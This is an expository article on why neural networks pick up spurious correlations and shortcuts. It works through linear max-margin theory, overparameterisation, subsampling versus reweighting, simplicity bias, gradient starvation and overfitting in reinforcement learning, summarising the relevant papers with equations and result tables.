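The second effect occurs even when all animals are equally clear and the cheapest fit ignores the background. Gradient descent reaches that fit only in the limit of infinite training, and along the way the model learns to use the background.

The four-point case can be solved exactly. Let $p$ be the share of majority examples and take the exponential loss $e^{-y h(x)}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. The average loss is

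$$L = p\,e^{-(w_{core} + w_{sp})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core} - w_{sp})}$$

With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dw_{core}}{dt} = p\,e^{-(w_{core} + w_{sp})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core} - w_{sp})}$$

$$\frac{dw_{sp}}{dt} = p\,e^{-(w_{core} + w_{sp})} - (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{core} - w_{sp})}$$

where $t$ is training time. Both weights start at zero, where the exponentials equal 1. The core weight therefore starts to grow at a rate of 1 and the spurious weight at a rate of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. For the cows and camels, $p = 0.9$ and this rate is 0.8, so the first step pushes the spurious weight almost as hard as the core weight.

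Adding the two equations leaves one that involves only $w_{core} + w_{sp}$, and subtracting them leaves one that involves only $w_{core} - w_{sp}$. Their solutions are $\ln(1 + 2pt)$ and $\ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$, which gives

$$w_{sp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_{core} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\ln(1 + 2pt) + \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)\Big]$$

For $p = 0.9$ the weights develop like this:

| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
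|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight settles near $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, where the many majority examples and the few exceptions push on it equally hard. After that, the spurious feature becomes less important only as the core weight grows. The core weight grows only like $\ln t$, because well-classified examples have a tiny exponential loss and hardly move the weights. Halving the ratio in the last column therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, as the step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 illustrates.

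A model like this still classifies correctly when only the background flips, because the margin is then $w_{core} - w_{sp}$, which is positive at every time $t > 0$. It fails when the flipped spurious feature is also much larger than it was in training, for example if the sand in the new photographs is much brighter. The feature has to be 2.2 times its training size at $t = 10$, and 5.8 times at $t = 1{,}000$. Statistical skew on its own is thus a milder fault than geometric skew, at least in this simplest case. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for all their easy tasks without geometric skew. They show that the contribution of the spurious feature relative to the core features shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

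To test this in neural networks, the researchers needed data with statistical skew but no geometric skew. They built a control set from two copies of a set of images, one in which an added feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. For the second set, they duplicated majority examples until the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both sets. Networks trained on the 10-to-1 set still lost more accuracy than those trained on the control set when the researchers changed the feature's size and its link to the label. This happened with 30,000 different digits and a simple network, and with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten versions of the added feature and a deeper network. In the CIFAR-10 test, even the network trained on the control set was not fully robust, so the two skews probably aren't the only causes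 of failure.

Giving the exceptions more weight removes statistical skew. If the majority and minority have equal total weight, $p$ is effectively 0.5, and the spurious weight in the equations above stays at zero. But adding weight is equivalent to duplicating examples, which doesn't change the geometry, so it can't remove geometric skew. This difference matters most for large models.

### Why a large model memorises the exceptions

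In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of models trained on two image datasets. A model is overparameterised when it is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.

The first dataset was Waterbirds, which contains images of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In its test images, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, which makes the score for the rare groups more reliable. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, with 162,770 used for training. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because most of the blond people pictured are women. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training data. Non-blond men and women are about equally common, so CelebA has only one small group,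 while Waterbirds has two.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the models with reweighting, which weights each example in inverse proportion to its group's share of the data. In the cow and camel photographs, an exception would count nine times as much as a majority example, and the background rule's error would rise from 10% to 50%. A small model that can't memorise the exceptions would then do better by using the animal's shape.

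| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network (width 1) | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every training example | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had a lower average error, so anyone who looked only at the average would have preferred them. With ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, so size did not create the problem. Reweighting helped the smaller models, but the larger ones lost that benefit.

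A large model can fit every example by using the background and memorising the exceptions, or by using the shape and memorising the animals that are hard to recognise. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever way requires less memorisation. Among the 100 photographs, there are 10 exceptions and 12 blurred or half-hidden animals, so training would favour the background because it leaves fewer photographs to memorise.

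They make the idea exact in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. Memorising an example then means adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which corrects the answer for that example and hardly affects any other. Each memorised example adds about the same amount to the squared norm of the weights, so the fit with the smallest norm is roughly the one that memorises the fewest examples.

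Suppose the spurious feature has almost no noise, while the core feature follows a bell curve around the label with a standard deviation of 1. The core feature falls on the wrong side of zero in about 16% of examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorise at least these, so its squared norm grows with the size of the whole training set. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, which might be 1% of the data.

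Sagawa and colleagues prove that under such conditions, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in about 2,000, but simulations with a 10% minority showed the same pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off around 55%. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group when the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious feature was noisier than the core feature.

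The proof assumes that the core feature is noisy, a case Nagarajan and colleagues excluded, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption need not always hold. In both accounts, though, a model that relies on the core feature needs large weights to fit the hard examples in a large majority group, and using the spurious feature avoids most of that increase in weight size.

### Why dropping majority examples beats reweighting

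This arithmetic suggests subsampling as an alternative to giving the minority more weight. Subsampling discards majority examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which keeps only 4.6% of the training images on Waterbirds and 3.4% on CelebA.

Reweighting and subsampling have similar aims, and in small models they often have similar effects. Their effects can differ in a large model that fits every training example. The max-margin classifier has to satisfy $y_i h(x_i) \ge 1$ for each example, and the weights on the losses don't appear in these conditions. A minority example that counts a hundred times as much still imposes the same condition, so long training leads to the same classifier with or without reweighting. (Group DRO, an objective that targets the worst group's loss, has similar trouble once a model fits every example.) Subsampling can change the classifier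 because discarding a majority example removes its condition. If the obscure animal with a clarity of 0.1 is among the discarded photographs, the classifier can rely on the core feature with a much smaller weight.

On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, a small one trained on all the data. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models also had lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

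Chaudhuri and colleagues found a similar gain when they kept a trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. When they repeated the comparison with each image reduced to four numbers, it rose from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A last layer with four inputs can hardly memorise thousands of images, so a tilted boundary is a better explanation than memorisation at that stage. Both explanations may apply to the full networks.

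Subsampling by group requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and developers often don't. They always have the labels, so they can balance the classes instead, but *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reduce worst-group accuracy. In the Waterbirds data, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1. Discarding landbirds to balance the classes also removed more than two thirds of the landbirds on water, which were already rare, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA the same procedure helped, because the rarest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and so lost no examples.

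LaBonte and colleagues also tried sampling the rarer class more often, or giving it more weight in the loss. On CelebA and a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the models overfitted the few minority examples that were repeated during training. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse, as one would expect if a model first learns from these examples and only later memorises them.

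### Model size after pretraining

Sagawa and colleagues enlarged a small network and a set of random features. Developers more often start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and adapt it to their task. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested several families of image and language models trained with ordinary ERM. Larger pretrained models did better for the worst group on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on CelebA, or in models trained from scratch. These results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that increasing model size did harm in reweighted training.

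LaBonte and colleagues add that the effect of model size depends on how the classes are balanced. With suitable balancing, larger pretrained models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points when they fitted every training example, and by up to 40 points when they did not. With no balancing or the wrong kind, greater size had no effect on worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most clearly on the online comments. The 40-point gains came from MultiNLI, where even the largest model never fitted all the training data and so can't have memorised every exception.

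Larger models therefore do not always rely more on shortcuts. A larger model can memorise more exceptions, but a larger pretrained model may also have better core features. Better core features would lower $\|w_{all}\|$ and raise $r$, which would reduce the shortcut's advantage. This explanation is plausible, but neither study measured the norms. In reinforcement learning, too, larger networks have often generalised better. The largest model that LaBonte and colleagues tested had 101 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's largest models.

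The linear theory also takes the features as given, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the mathematics to a two-layer network with one core and one spurious feature, and proves that training prioritizes the spurious one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger training steps make networks more robust to spurious correlations.

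## Which feature a neural network learns first

A neural network learns some features much more slowly than others. If a feature it learns quickly already predicts nearly every label, little error remains to make the network learn a slower one.

Simplicity bias is a network's preference for simple features over complex ones. It has been a popular explanation of why networks generalise, since a simple rule is less likely to fit noise. The bias does harm when the spurious feature is the simpler one. For example, a network trained to recognise cows may rely on the colour of the ground because it is simpler than a cow's outline.

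### Digits stacked on vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10 into one image. Every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label.

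To find out which half of the image a trained network used, they replaced the digit in each test image with one from a randomly chosen image, so that it was unrelated to the label, and left the vehicle alone. Then they did the reverse. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for guessing here and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Network | Digits scrambled | Vehicles scrambled |
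|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the vehicles had essentially no effect even on the networks' confidence. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so they were not too hard to learn. The minimum-norm linear fit would have split the weight evenly between two equally clear features, but these networks relied on only one.

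Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which a simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. The simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature scored 100% on test data. Networks trained with it scored about 95%, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that feature. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. The bias toward the simple feature reduced accuracy even on new data from the same source. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help much, since they all relied on the same feature.

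These were small networks trained from scratch. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later revisited the stacked images and reports that networks generally do respond to the vehicles if one looks only at the strongest components of their weights. Scrambling tests what determines a network's output, so it may miss some of what the network has learned.

### What counts as simple

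Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if drawing the boundary between the classes takes fewer straight pieces. In their artificial data, a single threshold separates the classes along the simple feature. Along a complex feature, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six thresholds.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias differently, as dependence on only a few directions in the space of inputs. To test for it, they combine one input's components along those directions with the remaining components of another input, and check that the network's output stays the same as for the first input. They count this as a bias only if a separate model can classify well from the remaining components. They prove that, under some technical conditions, very wide networks with one hidden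 layer can rely on one feature with a straight boundary and ignore any number of features with more complicated boundaries. They also found dependence on a few directions in networks trained on Waterbirds.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) shows that early in training, the neurons that matter line up along a few directions, however many neurons the network has. On some data, the bias toward simple features grows stronger late in training, so training longer does not reliably remove it.

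*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training dynamics, distinguishes two more senses of simplicity. Networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics, and they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, but neither tendency is just a version of the other. Networks might even be biased towards patterns that occur often in the training data, rather than towards simplicity itself, if those patterns also tend to look simple.

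A definition that makes predictions about the amount of data comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits it takes to write a rule down. Their idealised learner picks the rule $p$ that gives the shortest description of the training labels, which means the smallest value of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

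where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule, $N$ the number of training examples and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that it takes to correct the rule's predictions. A short, inaccurate rule wins when $N$ is small. As $N$ grows, accuracy matters more.

Suppose the background rule for cows and camels takes 100 bits to describe and a perfect shape rule takes 10,000. If the background rule is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after $9{,}900 / 0.47$, or about 21,000, photographs. If only 1% of the photographs are exceptions, the number rises to roughly 120,000. If there are no exceptions, the background rule needs no correction, so it always gives the shorter description.

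More data can also do harm. If images from each source carry a complicated signature, the most accurate rule may be one that recognises the source and then uses whatever best predicts the label there. That rule is long, so it becomes worthwhile only with a lot of data. The learner then stops using the core feature. Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with a misleading colour and with watermarks that differed between sources. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched features in the order that the theory predicts.

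### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent arrives at one feature rather than another partly because well-classified examples change the weights very little, which description length doesn't explain. With the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, an example's gradient is proportional to $1/(1 + e^m)$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5, whichever feature produced the margin.

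The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the idea precisely. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

A linear model is enough to see the effect. Suppose the animal's shape and the background both agree with the label in every example, with strengths $s_{core}$ and $s_{sp}$, and add the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives each feature's contribution to the margin:

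$$z_{core} = \frac{s_{core}^2}{\mu (1 + e^{m})}, \qquad z_{sp} = \frac{s_{sp}^2}{\mu (1 + e^{m})}, \qquad m = z_{core} + z_{sp}$$

A stronger background raises the total margin $m$, which lowers $z_{core}$. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $s_{core} = 1$, the shape contributes 3.4 to the margin when it is the only feature. When there is also a background three times as strong as the shape, the shape contributes 0.5 and the background contributes 4.7. If the background flips, the margin becomes $0.5 - 4.7 = -4.2$ and the model answers incorrectly.

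Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs for two features that overlap only partly in the examples. They assume a network so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights and its features hardly change during training. This assumption seriously limits what the proof can show about which features a network builds, but their experiments don't depend on it. In one experiment, a small network learned a curved boundary between two crescents of points. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, a penalty on the weights and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs restored it, as one would expect if large margins were starving the other feature.

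Starvation occurs only if the network learns one feature before the others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious feature to be learned first, again for nearly linear networks. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the examples, its strength times $2\alpha - 1$ must exceed the strength of the core feature. At 90% agreement, the background must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the shape.

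The training procedure also affects which features a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they relied mainly on colour at first and mainly on shape only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, while smaller batches, which make the training steps more random, reduced it. Agents in maze games can show a similar preference for colour.

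### A proof for a network that learns its features

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, follows a nonlinear network through ordinary training. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all either 1 or −1:

- The first two numbers determine the label. It is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Either number alone agrees with the label only half the time.
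- The third number is the shortcut. It agrees with the label in a share $1 - \lambda$ of the examples, so $\lambda$ is the share of the minority group.
- The other $d - 3$ numbers are coin flips.

The network has one layer of $p$ neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_j$. All the weights start at a small scale $\theta$. Training uses new examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise any.

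The shortcut weight grows faster at first because the third number is correlated with the label on its own, while neither of the first two numbers is. If a neuron is active for all four combinations of the first two numbers, their contributions to the updates of its XOR weights cancel. A contribution remains only when those two numbers determine whether the neuron is active. At the start, with $d$ inputs of similar weight, that happens in only about one in $\sqrt{d}$ examples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a step with learning rate $\eta$ adds about $\eta(|w_{sp}| + \theta)$ to the size of the shortcut weight and at most about $\eta(|w_{sig}| + \theta/\sqrt{d})$ to the size of the XOR weight. Both can grow exponentially, but with 10,000 inputs the $\theta$ term is about 100 times as large for the shortcut.

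Training then goes through three phases:

1. Sign alignment. A neuron helps the shortcut only if its output weight and its weight on the third number have the same sign. Where they differ, training pushes the weight on the third number through zero. This takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps, a tiny part of the run.
2. Exponential growth. The shortcut weight now grows in proportion to its own size. After on the order of $\log\log d / \eta$ steps, the network's answer equals the third number for almost every input. Majority examples have a margin of about $w_{sp}^2$ and minority examples about $-w_{sp}^2$, while the XOR weight is still close to its starting size.
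3. Suppression. The majority examples have large margins and push only weakly, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The push on the XOR feature also shrinks, roughly in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the margins. This phase takes up most of training.

The third phase is starvation in a network that learns its own features. Under the theorem, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, final accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on the majority group and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority group. As $d$ grows, these approach 100% and 0%. Margalit Glasgow had already proved in 2024 that a network of this kind learns XOR from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut. With suitable starting weights, the shortcut still dominates after a similar number of examples, which would have been enough to learn the core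 feature if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem requires an extreme correlation, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. The minority share therefore has to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Only the suppression phase depends on this. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the growth of the shortcut reaches a balance at

$$\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is about 2.2 for a minority of 10%. This is the same balance as in the linear case. Since the margins stop growing, the push on the XOR feature no longer dies away.

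LaBonte and Muthukumar work out what happens next for a single idealised neuron. The XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ until it overtakes the shortcut. If it starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times, measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Minority share | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
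|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 570 |

Simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons support this picture. When the minority was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, which never disappeared entirely. Such a split would help explain why retraining only the last layer can work. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the evidence preliminary, and there is still no proof for the whole network.

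### When a stronger shortcut helps

According to the table, a stronger correlation should delay the core feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found the opposite in some small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each input was a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in the 16,384 training examples, then tested on 2,048 sequences in which it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if it got all of these right at any check during training. The table shows the share of 30 random seeds that succeeded. (A head is a component that selects which items in the sequence to combine.)

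| Network | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose shortcut saturation as the explanation. At 90% agreement, the network quickly learns the shortcut, so the majority examples have almost no loss and produce little gradient. The network still gets the exceptions wrong, so they produce most of the gradient. A two-layer network has room to learn the sum from them, while in a one-layer network both rules compete for the same parameters. In the successful networks, attention did move away from the largest number after relying on it early in training.

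The gradients support only part of this account. At 90% agreement, the exceptions' gradients were on average 17 to 27 times as large as the majority's in two-layer networks. But the ratio was still about 9 to 11 in one-layer networks, nearly all of which kept relying on the shortcut. A stalled network would be expected to have a ratio of 9, because nine majority examples balance each exception. So saturation may give a network the opportunity to learn the core feature, but it isn't enough on its own. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

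The finding that imbalance helps also has limits. With a stronger penalty on the weights, 21 of the 30 largest networks succeeded at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later fell back to about the performance the shortcut alone would give. In a variant that used remainders after division by three, the best network had one layer rather than two.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The XOR theorem concerns a vanishing minority and limited training time, whereas Chou and Hoang kept at least 10% exceptions and trained for 15,000 passes through the data. In both settings, the network learns the shortcut first and can learn the core feature later if there are enough exceptions and training.

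They differ on what a stronger correlation does, probably because the core features differ in difficulty. XOR is learnable without any shortcut. At 50% agreement the largest number has no predictive value, so the two-layer, two-head networks that failed there failed because they didn't learn the sum, not because they relied on the largest number. In an easier version, with numbers from 0 to 10, the same design succeeded with every seed at 50%, so imbalance could not improve the success rate. A shortcut may therefore help a network start learning a task that is otherwise too hard. The benefit must disappear somewhere above 90% agreement, since at 100% there are no exceptions to learn from. Chou and Hoang tested neither that range nor methods such as subsampling, so their result is weak evidence against balancing real datasets.

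### Background features that predict nothing

These accounts all assume that a network learns a spurious feature because it helps predict the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks can also learn background features that have no correlation with the label. In the paper's model, core features predict every label perfectly and are separate from the background features, which are always positive for both classes in training and negative in the test.

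The cause is again the ReLU function. During training, a neuron tends to become active for one class, say camels, and inactive for the other. Camel examples increase the neuron's weight on a background feature, because a larger output helps the network classify them. Cow examples would decrease that weight by the same amount, but they have almost no effect because the neuron is inactive for them. The background weight therefore grows along with the core weight. In a linear network, every example affects every neuron, so the increases and decreases cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear network doesn't pick up the background features.

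Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on both a core feature and a background feature. A training image with a value of 0.5 for each gives an output of 1. If the background value changes to −0.5, the sum is zero and the neuron no longer responds to the animal. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can reach almost zero error on the training distribution and still have a substantial error after such a shift. In tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, brightening a line that appeared in every image lowered accuracy, which looks like a related failure.

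The evidence from large networks is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text that is unusually robust to distribution shift. The copies did about as well as CLIP on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the remaining gap, because such correlations should affect the copy and the original equally. This doesn't quite follow, because a copy fitted only to the training images might reproduce CLIP's representations from different features, including spurious ones.

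The theoretical result still holds, and it implies a limit on what balanced data can achieve. Photographing equal numbers of cows and camels on every background removes the correlation between animal and background, but a network may still learn to depend on something that all those backgrounds share. A crossed test wouldn't detect this dependence, because it only recombines the animals with backgrounds that the network has already seen.

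## Reinforcement learning agents that memorise the layouts they trained on

An image classifier can get a perfect training score by memorising each picture's label. A game-playing agent can similarly memorise the levels it trains on, and for years the usual tests could not detect this.

Suppose an agent trains on ten mazes and receives the whole map at every step. It can learn to locate the valuable objects and walk around the walls to reach them, which works in any maze. But if only one of the ten mazes has a block in the top left corner, that block also predicts which moves will succeed. A policy can use the block to recognise the maze and repeat the route that earned a reward there. The block is a spurious feature because it has no connection with the right route in a new maze. Ten mazes produce a limited number of different maps, so a large network can memorise an action for each one.

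### Testing agents where they trained

Researchers often scored agents in their training environments because reinforcement learning traditionally had no separate test stage, and agents just kept learning. As a result, some high scores on Atari video games, long the standard benchmark, did not reflect general skill at the games. A search program called Brute, which optimises a fixed sequence of button presses without looking at the screen, once beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

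Researchers responded by adding randomness to the tests. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With random starts, the agent begins somewhere unfamiliar. A fixed sequence of button presses fails under either change, but a policy that pairs screens with actions can still recover if it reaches a screen it has seen before.

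A better test uses levels the agent has never played. Splitting an existing game's levels between training and testing, as one benchmark did with *Sonic the Hedgehog*, leaves few to train on. With procedural generation, a program builds each level from a random seed, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and reserve some seeds for testing.

### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues used this approach with small mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The simplest maze is an empty 9-by-9 room with five objects. Two objects add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 points ends the game, so the best possible score is 2.1. An agent that hasn't taken the key within 200 steps loses a point.

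The researchers also made a version that an agent can only memorise. In each training maze, they reversed the sign of each object's reward with a probability of one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. An object's appearance then gives no clue to its value. The table shows the average scores of the three agents that did best in training, using convolutional networks (the standard type for images):

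| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards, training | Ordinary rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Agents trained with ordinary rewards all scored perfectly on their training mazes, but their scores on new mazes ranged from useless to perfect. When the rewards were random, the agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost completely.

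An agent's capacity to memorise doesn't determine whether it will generalise. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. After training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, agents with convolutional networks scored 2.0 on new mazes, while agents with fully connected networks, which lack this tendency, scored 1.6. Larger convolutional networks were better than the fully connected ones at memorising 10,000 mazes with random rewards (1.6 against 1.3) and still did better on new ordinary mazes.

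Zhang and colleagues then retested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the simplest mazes, scores stayed high even for agents that failed on new mazes. Recordings of one agent, trained on ten mazes with tunnel-like walls, suggest why. When sticky actions pushed it off its route, it soon got back, probably because its own random moves in training had taken it through the neighbouring squares. But when it started in a distant part of a maze it could normally solve, it stayed in one corner until time ran out. The researchers compare this behaviour to a "soft" lookup table.

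Another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, had learned to navigate and easily found its way from a random start. It had memorised only which objects were valuable in each maze. Testing on new mazes exposes both kinds of memorisation, including this one, which random starts can't expose.

### How many levels CoinRun takes

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the problem shrinks as the number of training levels grows. In their simple platform game, CoinRun, the character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles that kill on contact, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. Levels differ in their length, height and obstacles.

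The researchers made eight training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They also trained an agent on an unbounded set, in which each episode brought a freshly generated level, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 test episodes with no further training. The whole experiment ran five times, with new training sets each time. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved by a small three-layer network and by a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN:

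| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. Even with 16,000, a gap of 1.7 points remained between its scores on training levels and new ones, although the game's goal never changes. The deeper network had almost closed the gap by 4,000 levels, but with 100 it did no better on new levels than the small network. A better architecture evidently helps only when the training levels have some variety.

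The small network's training score also fell by ten points as the number of levels grew, presumably because it could no longer memorise them all. In a harder variant with several coins, the training score eventually rose with more levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones. The agent needed still more levels to generalise in a maze game where it could see only nearby cells. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of them but 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

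The researchers also tried to reduce overfitting with the number of levels fixed at 500:

- An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, noticeably narrowed the gap.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also helped, but less.
- Data augmentation improved the score on new levels. It covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, gave a similar kind of improvement.
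- Added randomness helped most. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased the reward for keeping the policy unpredictable.

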